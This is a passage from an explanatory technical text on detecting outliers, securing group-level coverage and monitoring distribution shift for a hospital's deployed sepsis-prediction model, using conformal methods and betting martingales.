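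The shared reference set is a bigger problem here because the proof requires each normal patient's p-value to be valid even given the earlier p-values. A run of small p-values suggests an unlucky reference set, and therefore more small ones to come. The adjusted p-values from Bates and colleagues solve this for a chosen share of reference sets, since they are independent once the reference set is fixed. When that share is 90%, the adjustment also raises the smallest possible p-value to about 4.6/n, so the hospital would need about 46,000 reference records instead of 9,999 to reach 0.0001.

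When staff check a flagged record, they learn whether it was an outlier, which can inform later decisions. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) cites 2025 work by Huo and colleagues that adds feedback to online testing. Timans and colleagues instead use feedback to test continuously whether the error rate of each of a set of candidate thresholds for flagging outliers has risen above a tolerance. Their method works under unknown shifts, but it needs the true answer after every decision, including for records that the hospital did not flag. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold over time, but not a hospital that keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

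### When the reference data already contain outliers

If nobody has checked the 9,999 reference records, some are probably faulty. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) found on nine data sets that such contamination usually makes the test too cautious, so it raises fewer false flags than allowed but misses more outliers.

For example, suppose 20 of 999 reference records have Fahrenheit temperatures and score higher than any normal patient's record. A normal patient's p-value is then at least 0.021, because at least 20 reference records score higher, so a threshold of 0.01 never produces a false flag. But a new Fahrenheit record is equally likely to hold any rank among the 21 Fahrenheit records, so its p-value is at most 0.01 only 10 times in 21. The hospital therefore misses more than half of these faults, whereas it would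 catch all of them with a clean reference set.

Contamination can also raise the false-positive rate if the outliers look less strange than normal patients. A software vendor's test records, filled with textbook values, might do this. Bashari and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate is at most

α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of normal and outlying reference records, and F is the expected share of the outlying ones that score at or below the threshold. In the worst case, F is 1. With 100 test records among 999 and α = 1%, the bound is then about 1.1%, so even heavy contamination does little damage to this guarantee. The greater danger is the loss of power.

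Deleting the strangest reference records removes normal patients as well. If the hospital deleted the 20 highest-scoring of 999 normal records, a test meant to flag 1% of normal patients would flag 2.9%. Bashari and colleagues propose that a person check the highest-scoring records, perhaps 50, and remove only confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this raised power considerably while keeping false positives under control, especially at strict thresholds. The theory guarantees the false-positive rate only approximately, because some outliers remain and the checking is selective. At our hospital, the check would remove the Fahrenheit records and keep the unusual but real record of the pregnant patient with sickle-cell disease.

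### Why no detector works for every outlier

Conformal tests limit false positives without assuming anything about outliers, but guaranteeing that a detector will also catch outliers is much harder. Machine-learning researchers call outlier detection "out-of-distribution detection". In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call it learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on normal data, can approach the lowest possible error rate for every combination of normal and outlier distributions in some class. They prove that this is impossible if the class contains all combinations, because normal data and outliers can overlap.

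Suppose 10% of normal patients have temperatures between 34 and 36 degrees. At two hospitals, faulty thermometers produce half of all records. The faulty readings are always between 34 and 36 at hospital A and always below 20 at hospital B. Developers at both hospitals train on the same data from normal patients, so they end up with the same detector.

The best rule at hospital A flags every reading between 34 and 36 degrees. It catches all the faults, and its only errors are the normal patients in that range, who make up 5% of all records. The best rule at hospital B flags readings below 20 and makes no errors. A detector that flags the range from 34 to 36 makes avoidable errors on 5% of the records at hospital B. One that accepts that range misses every fault at hospital A. More normal data can't show which detector to use, because it contains no information about the faults.

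Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that learning a good detector is impossible if the only assumption is that normal data and outliers never overlap. This rules out uniform learning, in which a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution in the class. It also rules out non-uniform learning, in which the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector but the amount of data it needs depends on the unknown distribution. Learning fails because any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and a gap could contain normal patients in one hospital and outliers in another.

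Further assumptions make the problem solvable. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results, which all apply when normal data and outliers do not overlap.

| Additional assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Outliers are more than a known distance from normal data | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
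| Either the normal data or the outliers have a density that changes smoothly, at a limited rate | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The normal region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Impossible in general with two or more measurements | Impossible in general with two or more measurements |
| The normal region is convex and the normal data have a density | Possible | Impossible in general, even with a known maximum width |

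If outliers are always more than a distance τ from normal data, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training record and flag the rest. This detector never misses an outlier, and its false positives become rarer as training records fill the normal region. If that region has a limited width, a finite number of balls of radius τ can cover it, so developers can choose the sample size in advance.

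Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out uniform learning for sufficiently rich classes. A class is rich in this sense if, for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, every division of a set into normal inputs and outliers is possible under some distributions in the class. For the theorem to apply, the class must also not restrict how probability is spread within the normal and outlier regions.

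The Fahrenheit records satisfy the assumption of a known distance, since no living patient has a temperature of 102 degrees Celsius. A fault that swaps two patients' temperatures violates this assumption, because both records can still look realistic. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own conditions: detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style, but developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

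### What common detectors measure

Most detectors for neural networks reuse a classifier that developers trained for another purpose. Some use its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, and treat low confidence as a sign of an outlier. Others use its features, the internal representation just before the logits, and measure their distance from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither low confidence nor distance shows whether an input belongs to the training distribution. In our hospital, a patient with a predicted sepsis probability of 0.45 is an uncertain case but may be typical of the training data, while the model may be very confident about the Fahrenheit record.

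One criticism of using features is that a classifier learns only what helps it separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A standard distance score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

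To find the best result that features could give on larger networks, they then trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers. A real detector could not do this because the outliers are unknown. Even this classifier could not fully separate the difficult cases, and its remaining error was above 5% for the largest network they tested, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data. They also used knowledge of the outliers to select the most useful dimensions of the feature space. This raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best dimensions for one kind of outlier made detection of other kinds worse.

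Logit scores produced false alarms and also missed outliers. Normal photographs of several objects produced high uncertainty because more than one label was correct, and the scores separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many outliers produced confident predictions. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of the outliers on average. Such a threshold is equivalent to a conformal test with a 5% false-positive rate, so the average power was below 40%. The limit for a lone outlier in a batch of 1,000 is 500 times stricter than that 5%.

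Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- Combining features and logits helped on some data sets but not consistently.
- Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers improved the detection of most new classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled.
- Adding an "outlier" class worked only when the later outliers resembled the training examples.
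- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the model itself. This uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate, so detection became worse with more data.

Models that estimate the probability density of normal data also have a limitation, though they seem better suited to detecting outliers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an outlier are proportional to p(x | outlier)/p(x | normal), and these models estimate only the denominator. Li and colleagues found that a density model that fit normal image features better could be worse at detecting outliers.

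These experiments show that common detectors can fail badly on outliers that resemble normal data, but the detectors may still work on obvious ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Garov and Chaudhuri are more optimistic, and suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between normal data and outliers. However, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) notes that the benchmarks treat the validation labels of ImageNet, a standard image collection, as correct, although other research documents how often those labels are wrong.

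Later work has done more to refine the scores than to answer the critique. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes scoring inputs by the gap between the largest logit and the others. In one comparison, this reduced the rate of accepted outliers by 2.26% relative to the simplest confidence score, a small gain next to the failure rates Li and colleagues measured. *CORE* (2026) agrees with part of the critique. It describes outliers with confident logits as a fundamental blind spot of logit scores, and finds that the performance of feature scores varies most between network architectures.

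A medical example shows the same weakness. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) examined a logit score on scans in which a network had outlined tumours. In both familiar and unfamiliar scans, the score was higher inside the outlined region than at its boundary, so it partly reflected position within the outline. A separate classifier using the network's features was more accurate, though both methods failed on one of the cases shown.

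Our hospital should therefore train its outlier score on the patient records instead of relying on the sepsis model's confidence. It can estimate the score's power by injecting known faults into held-out records. It needs a separate estimate for each kind of fault because the best features differ between kinds of outlier. For example, a score that catches every Fahrenheit record may still miss most of the swapped temperatures.

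## Keeping guarantees for rare groups and edge cases

An outlier test may flag a pregnant patient with sickle-cell disease, but her record is genuine and she still needs a prediction. The hospital's coverage guarantee offers her little because it holds only on average over all patients. Suppose prediction sets contain the true outcome for 95% of the patients in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and never for anyone else. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the hospital would meet a 90% guarantee even though every prediction set for the remaining 5% of patients was wrong.

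Rare outcomes have the same problem. For example, a useless model might put every patient's probability of sepsis at 4%. The 960 patients a day without sepsis then get a nonconformity score of 0.04, and the 40 with sepsis get 0.96. With a large reference set, the threshold for 95% coverage is 0.04, so every prediction set is {no sepsis}. Coverage is 96%, above the target, but the sets miss every case of sepsis.

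### Why no method can cover every patient

Statisticians call the average rate marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that

P(Y is in the prediction set | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for almost every possible input x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that coverage for older patients was high enough to compensate. Conditional coverage would rule this out.

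No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution when the inputs are continuous measurements, because no reference patient has exactly the same measurements as the new one. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). A second population could be identical to the first, except that the drug has a completely different effect within a tiny range around the new patient's measurements. If the range is small enough, the reference data will almost never include anybody in that range. The data look the same in both populations, so the method returns the same prediction set, which has to be valid in both.

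In the second population, the new patient's blood pressure could change by any amount. The set must therefore include each possible number with probability at least 95%, which makes its expected length infinite. In our hospital, the set would have to include "sepsis" and "no sepsis" at least 95% of the time each, so it would contain both at least 90% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the range could always be smaller.

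The hospital could rule out the second population by assuming that risk changes smoothly with the measurements, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. Predicting an average instead of an individual outcome doesn't avoid the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for conditional means and medians.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, whether or not anyone has named the group. A hospital can meet this guarantee by raising marginal coverage to 99.5%. Misses would then affect at most 0.5% of the population, so even if they all fell in one group of the minimum size, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But 99.5% coverage usually requires much larger prediction sets, and Barber and colleagues prove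 that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution.

### Separate thresholds for groups and outcomes

The hospital can get a stronger guarantee by naming the groups it wants to protect. In Mondrian conformal prediction, it divides the reference patients into non-overlapping groups and computes a threshold from each group's scores. A new patient gets her own group's threshold. The ranking argument then applies within each group, so average coverage in each group is also at least 1 − α.

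With the single threshold of 0.70, the sets missed 2% of outcomes for patients under 70 and 17% for older patients. With separate thresholds, both rates would be about 5%, and the older patients would get larger sets. The care-home contract would no longer reduce coverage to 89%, because it changed the mix of age groups but not the patients within each group.

The hospital can also group patients by outcome. It doesn't know a new patient's outcome, so it compares each possible answer with its own threshold. It computes the threshold for "sepsis" from reference patients who developed sepsis, and the threshold for "no sepsis" from the others. At least 95% of patients who develop sepsis then have "sepsis" in their sets, on average over reference sets. To meet this guarantee, the useless model would have to include "sepsis" in everybody's set. The guarantee also holds under label shift, such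 as the bad winter with 80 cases a day, because septic patients still look the same.

However, each threshold now relies on fewer patients. A reference set of 1,000 ordinary patients contains about 40 with sepsis. Coverage follows a Beta distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points for patients with sepsis, compared with 0.7 for those without. Dividing the 40 further by age or ward would soon leave groups with only a few patients.

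### Overlapping groups and neighbourhoods

A 75-year-old on dialysis belongs to at least two groups that the hospital might want to protect. Setting a separate threshold for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would mean splitting patients into 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of reference patients.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by giving each group an adjustment. A patient's threshold is the sum of the adjustments for all the groups she belongs to. The method chooses the adjustments to minimise the pinball loss, which for a score S and a threshold g is

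(1 − α)(S − g) if S ≥ g, and α(g − S) if S < g.

At a 95% target, the fit penalizes a threshold 19 times as much per unit for being too low as for being too high, so the best single threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores. The hospital fits the threshold to the scores of both the reference patients and the new patient. The new patient's score depends on which answer the hospital is testing, and it includes an answer in the set if that answer's score is no higher than the fitted threshold.

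At the minimum, a slight change to any one adjustment cannot reduce the loss. If we ignore scores that fall exactly on the threshold, this means that 95% of the members of each group, including the new patient, must score below their thresholds. She is exchangeable with the other members of her group, so she has a 95% chance of scoring below her threshold.

If the scores are continuous, coverage in a group exceeds the target by at most

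(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population).

With five groups and 1,000 reference patients, a group that makes up 20% of the population has coverage between 95% and 97.5%. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so coverage is still at least 95%, but the sets could contain both answers every time. A randomised version achieves exactly 95% in every group.

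The method also works with weights instead of group membership. For a chosen family of weight functions f, the randomised version ensures that

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0,

where C is 1 if the set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. Setting f to 1 for everybody gives marginal coverage. Setting it to 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group, and a weight that rises with age gives coverage for a hypothetical population with more old people. If the family contained every possible f, the condition would amount to conditional coverage, which is unattainable.

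Gibbs and colleagues tested the method by predicting violent crime rates in American communities, with 650 communities in the reference set and a coverage target of 90%. They weighted the communities by the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached the target only on the unweighted average, while their method also reached it under all four weightings. Their method also improved coverage in the communities with the highest percentages, which they had not listed as groups.

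Localised calibration uses weights that are largest for patients similar to a given one and fall towards zero with distance. There are infinitely many such neighbourhoods, so Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty on how much the threshold can vary. Coverage is then no longer exact in each neighbourhood, but the shortfall can be estimated from the fitted threshold. In the crime data, estimated coverage was low for older communities. A hospital could use these estimates to find neighbourhoods where it should collect more cases.

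Barber and colleagues propose a stricter version. They compute a threshold for every ball-shaped neighbourhood that contains a large enough share of the reference patients, then give each patient the highest threshold among the neighbourhoods that contain that patient. This works well when there are only a few measurements per patient and many reference patients. When there are more than twice as many measurements per patient as reference patients, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is as demanding as protecting every group of that size.

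### How many cases a rare group needs

A group's threshold is finite only if the group has at least 1/α − 1 reference cases, rounded up, as Han and Qu (2026) note in *The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift*. That is 9 cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the position (1 − α)(n + 1) lies beyond the largest score, so the hospital has to include every possible answer, which keeps the guarantee valid but gives no information about the patient.

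With nine cases, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. Coverage averages 90% over reference sets, but any particular set has a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of giving coverage below 80%. The table shows what more reliable thresholds require, assuming independent cases and continuous scores.

| Target coverage | Cases for a finite threshold | Cases for 95% confidence of reaching the target | Cases for a standard deviation of a tenth of the permitted miss rate |
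|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | About 900 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | About 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | About 9,900 |

The third column uses the largest score as the threshold and the same calculation used for the 299 quiet replays before launch. The last column uses the ordinary conformal threshold and, at a 90% target, describes a group whose coverage is typically within one percentage point of 90%.

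Our hospital sees three pregnant patients with sickle-cell disease a year. It would need nine cases, or three years of records, for a finite threshold at 90%, and 99 cases, or 33 years, for one at 99%. Thirty similar hospitals could together collect nine cases in about five weeks and 99 in 13 months, but the guarantee would hold only if their patients were exchangeable with ours. That is doubtful, because Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

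### When the group itself has changed

Separate thresholds work only while the patients within each group stay the same. If a new strain changes how sepsis develops in children, developers can no longer use children's old scores to set the right threshold. Han and Qu ask how many new outcomes developers then need. They assume that developers have labelled cases from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled inputs from after it, and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed in any way.

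New inputs alone are not enough to guarantee coverage of a given outcome after a distribution shift. Suppose 40 patients a day have an unfamiliar combination of signs, and 40 other patients develop sepsis. The unfamiliar patients might all develop sepsis or none might, and their records would look the same either way. If they all do, they make up half of the sepsis cases, so 95% coverage of sepsis requires including it in the prediction sets of at least 36 of them. If none do, those 36 warnings are unnecessary. A method that doesn't use new outcomes must accept the unnecessary warnings or risk missing real cases. Covariate shift and label shift are exceptions because they limit how the outcomes can change.

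A valid threshold needs few new outcomes, only the 9 or 19 in the table. Accurate thresholds need many more. To ensure with probability 1 − δ that every class is covered and every threshold is within ε of its ideal value, the number of new labelled cases per class must grow in proportion to

log(K/δ) / ε²,

where K is the number of classes. Take a 90% target, two outcomes, a 95% chance of success and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Han and Qu's formula then gives about 3,500 cases of each outcome as sufficient for an accuracy of 0.05, and about 14,000 for 0.025. Going from two classes to 60 increases the number per class by less than 80%.

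To show that the growth in 1/ε² is unavoidable, Han and Qu construct two populations that have identical inputs but ideal thresholds slightly more than 2ε apart. Any method that finds both thresholds to within ε can tell the populations apart. Telling them apart requires a number of outcomes proportional to 1/ε², and additional inputs don't help. The logarithm appears because the thresholds must be accurate for all classes at once. Han and Qu acknowledge that this rate is already known from estimating several quantiles together. Their lower bound applies to the accuracy of thresholds in constructed worst cases, not to the total size of the prediction sets.

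The main experiment used recordings of people's joint movements during 60 actions, such as reading or throwing. Thresholds were set using recordings of one group of people and tested on another. Overall coverage stayed near the 90% target, but it was about 70% for the worst action and below 80% for ten of the 60. Setting a separate threshold for each action, using recordings of the first group, closed a substantial part of the gap.

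This remedy failed when the sensor, people and views were all different. On the five actions that the two data sets shared, overall coverage fell to about half the target, and for one action the prediction sets never contained the right answer. In this test and two milder ones, about 25 new labelled examples per action restored coverage to nearly what plentiful labels would give. With only 25 examples, however, the standard deviation of coverage is about five percentage points.

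Using the model's own guesses in place of new labels helped little in the classes whose coverage had collapsed. Even under ideal conditions, it reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.08, because the guesses were least reliable in those classes.

Sharma and Dutta found a similar failure in models that match images to text. On a collection of sketches, overall coverage was about 86%, but coverage for the worst class was close to zero. Class-wise thresholds helped on the original data but not on the shifted data. None of the diagnostics they computed from the original data predicted the failure. Better coverage for the weakest groups can also require larger prediction sets, as Zhou and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*.

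If the hospital collects new labels at random, many classes may end up with too few. Han and Qu simulated 345 classes and required 91 cases in each, or 31,395 labels in total. That was enough for finite thresholds that reach 90% coverage in every class at once with high probability. When they drew the same number of labels at random from a stream in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, about 59% of classes had too few cases.

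### The edge case nobody has named

All these methods protect only the groups or neighbourhoods that somebody has specified. Suppose ten patients under 70 take a new heart drug that keeps the pulse slow even during a severe infection. A 5% miss rate among the 800 patients under 70 allows 40 misses a day, so the prediction sets could be wrong for all ten without breaking the guarantee for their age group.

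The hospital could try to protect every group down to a certain size by raising marginal coverage, but the number of reference patients needed rises quickly as the groups get smaller. Three patients a year out of 365,000 is about eight in a million. Guaranteeing 95% coverage for every group of that size would take at least 2.4 million reference patients, and nearly every set would probably contain both answers. Localised calibration doesn't solve the problem if the hospital doesn't record the drug, or if the measure of similarity gives it little weight. An outlier test might flag some of these patients but miss others.

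Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends looking for rare groups and edge cases before the system meets them. Machine-learning developers usually gather as much data as they can, often from records collected for another purpose, so the data may not cover the conditions of use. Safety engineers first define the conditions in which a system should work, then divide these into scenarios and assess the likelihood and severity of the harms in each. Developers can then collect data for every scenario and add examples where the model performs badly.

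At our hospital, doctors and pharmacists could list conditions and drugs that change the usual signs of infection. Patients taking the heart drug would then be a named group with its own reference cases. The hospital would know in advance that it needs a fallback for groups with too few cases.

The list will never be complete, so Dietterich also recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm. Some near misses are hard to see in the data. He describes a car that passes a pedestrian at the required distance of two metres, but only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. Similarly, if a nurse ignores a prediction of "no sepsis" and gets a patient treated in time, the hospital should record the override even though the patient recovered.

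If several of these patients are taking the same drug, the hospital can define a new group. It should then collect reference data from all patients on the drug, or a random sample of them. The near misses would make poor reference data because staff noticed them when the model was wrong. Their scores would be unusually high, making the threshold too high and the sets larger than necessary. If the hospital adds the extra cases to its general reference set, it should reweight the data, because patients on the drug would otherwise be over-represented.

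## Detecting that the stream has changed

The care-home contract tripled the number of older patients, but none of the records were faulty. To notice such a change, the hospital has to keep comparing many recent patients with the reference data for as long as the model runs. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single comparison, and each repetition makes a false alarm more likely.

### Why repeating a test fails

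Independent daily tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm within 100 days. If the hospital tests each hour's patients instead, the chance reaches 82% within a week.

Testing all the data since launch slows the growth in the chance of a false alarm, because successive tests share most of their data, but it doesn't stop it. For a test of an average at the 5% level, ten equally spaced looks raise that chance to about 19%, and 100 looks raise it to about 37%. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the largest standardised average so far grows without limit, though extremely slowly, even if nothing has changed. Anyone who keeps testing against a fixed threshold will therefore eventually get a significant result.

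The hospital could divide a 5% false-alarm allowance equally among all the hourly tests in a year, which leaves 0.0006% for each. This is valid, but the guarantee ends with the year and weak evidence doesn't accumulate from one hour to the next, two problems that betting solves.

### Betting that something has changed

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each patient arrives, that the patient will look unusual. The bets must be fair if nothing has changed. If bet t multiplies the gambler's wealth M by a factor b_t, this means that

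M_t = M_(t−1) × b_t, with E[b_t | everything seen so far] ≤ 1.

The gambler cannot go into debt, so b_t is never negative. Under these two conditions, Ville's inequality limits the chance that wealth ever reaches a level c when nothing has changed:

P(M_t ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c, or at a fixed time T if that comes earlier. Fair bets cannot raise expected wealth, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Wealth is never negative, so the expected final wealth is also at least c × P(reaching c by time T). That probability is therefore at most 1/c. The bound does not depend on T, so it holds however long the monitor runs. A hospital that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if staff check the wealth after every patient.

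A conformal test martingale applies this idea to conformal p-values. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, as wealth does when every bet is fair.) The monitor ranks each new patient's score among all the scores so far, including those of earlier patients in the stream, and breaks ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are independent because each patient is ranked only against earlier ones, so knowing that the tenth patient has the third-highest score so far gives no information about the order of the first nine. *Retrain or not retrain* recommends running such a martingale alongside any prediction algorithm to detect when the algorithm needs retraining.

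### A worked example

Suppose that each bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 if the patient's p-value is below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. The bet is fair, because 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Now a new infection makes patients look stranger, so that 80% of p-values are below 0.5. The logarithms of the factors add up, so the typical growth per patient is

0.8 × ln 1.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 = 0.186.

Wealth reaches 100 when its natural logarithm reaches 4.6, which takes about 4.6/0.186, or 25 patients. At 1,000 patients a day, that is 36 minutes.

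The delay is longer if normal patients came first. Half of their p-values fall below 0.5, so the typical change in log wealth per patient is 0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5, or −0.144. After 100 normal patients, wealth has typically fallen to less than a millionth, although its expected value is still 1 because a few runs win enormous amounts. Once the infection arrives, recovering the loss takes 14.4/0.186, or about 77, more patients, for a total delay of about 102 patients.

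The size of the bet also limits which shifts the hospital can detect. With these factors, wealth grows only if more than 63% of p-values are below 0.5. If the infection raised the share to 60%, wealth would keep falling, and the hospital would probably never get an alarm. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, wealth grows at any share above 52.5%, but detecting the 80% shift takes about 83 patients instead of 25.

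Practical monitors therefore adjust the bets using earlier p-values. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* describes two versions. One doesn't estimate the distribution of the p-values, but it reacts mainly when they become too small or too large overall. The other estimates their distribution as it runs, so it reacts to more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period. In *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, Vovk tested conformal martingales on sequences of zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones changes. They worked well in simple cases, but Vovk concluded that their efficiency could be greatly improved.

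### When the change comes late

The 77-day delay arises because the gambler keeps losing money before the change, when no bet can make a profit on average. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that when a constant bet loses wealth in normal operation, its expected delay grows in proportion to the length of the normal period. A gambler who started on the day of the change would have no losses to recover, but nobody knows that day in advance. Several monitors therefore start a new gambler with every patient, though they differ in how they fund the gamblers.

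One option is to divide the original stake of 1 among all of them. Each gambler holds cash until it is time to start, and Ville's inequality applies to their total wealth. Liu and colleagues give the gambler who starts with patient s a share of

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

These shares add up to 1 and shrink only slightly faster than 1/s. A gambler who starts after 100,000 normal patients receives about one part in 19 million and has to grow it to 100. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 115 patients.

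The CUSUM procedure, which dates from 1954, instead gives every gambler a new stake of 1 and raises an alarm when the richest one reaches c. A gambler with less than 1 can never overtake one who is just starting, so the hospital only needs to track the highest wealth C, which follows the rule C_t = max(C_(t−1), 1) × b_t. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up everyone's wealth, so its total R follows the rule R_t = (R_(t−1) + 1) × b_t.

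With a new stake added for every patient, some gambler will eventually be lucky and cause a false alarm, but the average time until this happens has a lower bound. While nothing has changed, the expected total grows by at most 1 per patient, the size of the new stake. The expected total when the alarm sounds is therefore no larger than the expected number of patients so far. Since the alarm sounds only when the total is at least c, a false alarm takes at least c patients on average. The same holds for CUSUM, because the richest gambler never has more than the total. Both procedures originally required known distributions before and after the change, and *E-detectors* extended them to much weaker assumptions.

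Backward confidence sequences give a similar guarantee by estimating a quantity, such as the average score. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the quantity's true value with a stated probability. The monitor computes one sequence forwards from launch and another backwards from the present, and raises an alarm if their intervals have no value in common. Because a new backward sequence starts with each patient, this method too sets a lower limit on the average time to a false alarm but doesn't limit the chance of ever having one.

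The table gives approximate delays, in patients, for the shift that puts 80% of p-values below 0.5.

| Rule | Change at launch | After 100 normal patients | After 100,000 | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler, alarm at 100 | 25 | 102 | 77,000 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one |
| Shared stake, alarm at 100 | 30 | 68 | 115 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one |
| CUSUM, alarm at 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | At least 100 patients on average before one |
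| Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 100,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 | At least 100,000 patients on average before one |

CUSUM's apparent advantage comes with a guaranteed average of only 100 patients before a false alarm, which is less than two and a half hours. Raising that average to 100 days increases the delay in detecting the shift to 62 patients. The stricter guarantee adds another 53 patients, or about an hour and a quarter, when the shift comes after 100 quiet days. This extra delay seems small, but it would rise to more than five days for a shift that made wealth grow at a hundredth of the rate.

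Better bets cannot entirely remove this added delay. Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time at which the change happens, even if its designers know both distributions exactly. The proof divides a long normal period into many short windows. The chances of a false alarm in the separate windows add up to at most 5%, so in some windows the monitor must almost never raise one. If a change happens at the start of such a window, the monitor needs correspondingly strong evidence to detect it quickly.

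### When shifted patients join the reference pool

Another weakness of conformal test martingales is that the pool of earlier scores keeps growing. After a change, the shifted patients' scores enter the pool, and later patients look normal by comparison. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time contamination.

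Suppose the hospital launches the monitor with 1,000 reference records on the day the patients change, and the p-values initially average 0.35 instead of 0.5. A day later, half of the pool is shifted patients. New patients look unusual only when compared with the old half, so the average p-value rises to 0.425. After nine days it is 0.485, and if the alarm hasn't sounded by then, it may never sound.

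*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows this in simulations of label shift. When the shift was present from the first observation, the martingales did not grow, because the shifted data were exchangeable with each other. When the shift came soon after deployment, only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected it, even though it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Contamination matters less when the change comes late, because after 100 days without a shift, a day's worth of shifted patients makes up only about 1% of the pool.

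### Betting against a fixed reference set

Shaer and colleagues avoid contamination by comparing every patient with the same reference set. Let u be the share of reference scores at or below the new patient's score. For normal patients, u would average 0.5 if the reference set were perfectly representative, but none is, and with 1,000 records the average is typically off by about 0.009. A gambler who noticed this could bet on it and typically reach a wealth of 20 within about 6,000 patients, so the hospital would have a false alarm after about six days.

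To prevent this, Shaer and colleagues charge the gambler a tax. They calculate a confidence band around the reference distribution, which contains the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. Its simplest version has a half-width of

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

which is 0.039 for n = 1,000 and δ = 10%. A bet of size η, between −1 and 1, multiplies wealth by

1 + κ × (η(u − 0.5) − |η|ε), where κ = 1/(0.5 + ε).

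The gambler pays a tax of |η|ε whatever the outcome. If the true distribution lies within the band, this tax is large enough to cancel any advantage from an unrepresentative reference set.

The method learns η from earlier patients with the online Newton step algorithm. The user must choose several settings, including a warm-up period without bets and a size below which bets are rounded to zero. Rounding saves money while nothing has changed but delays the reaction to a change.

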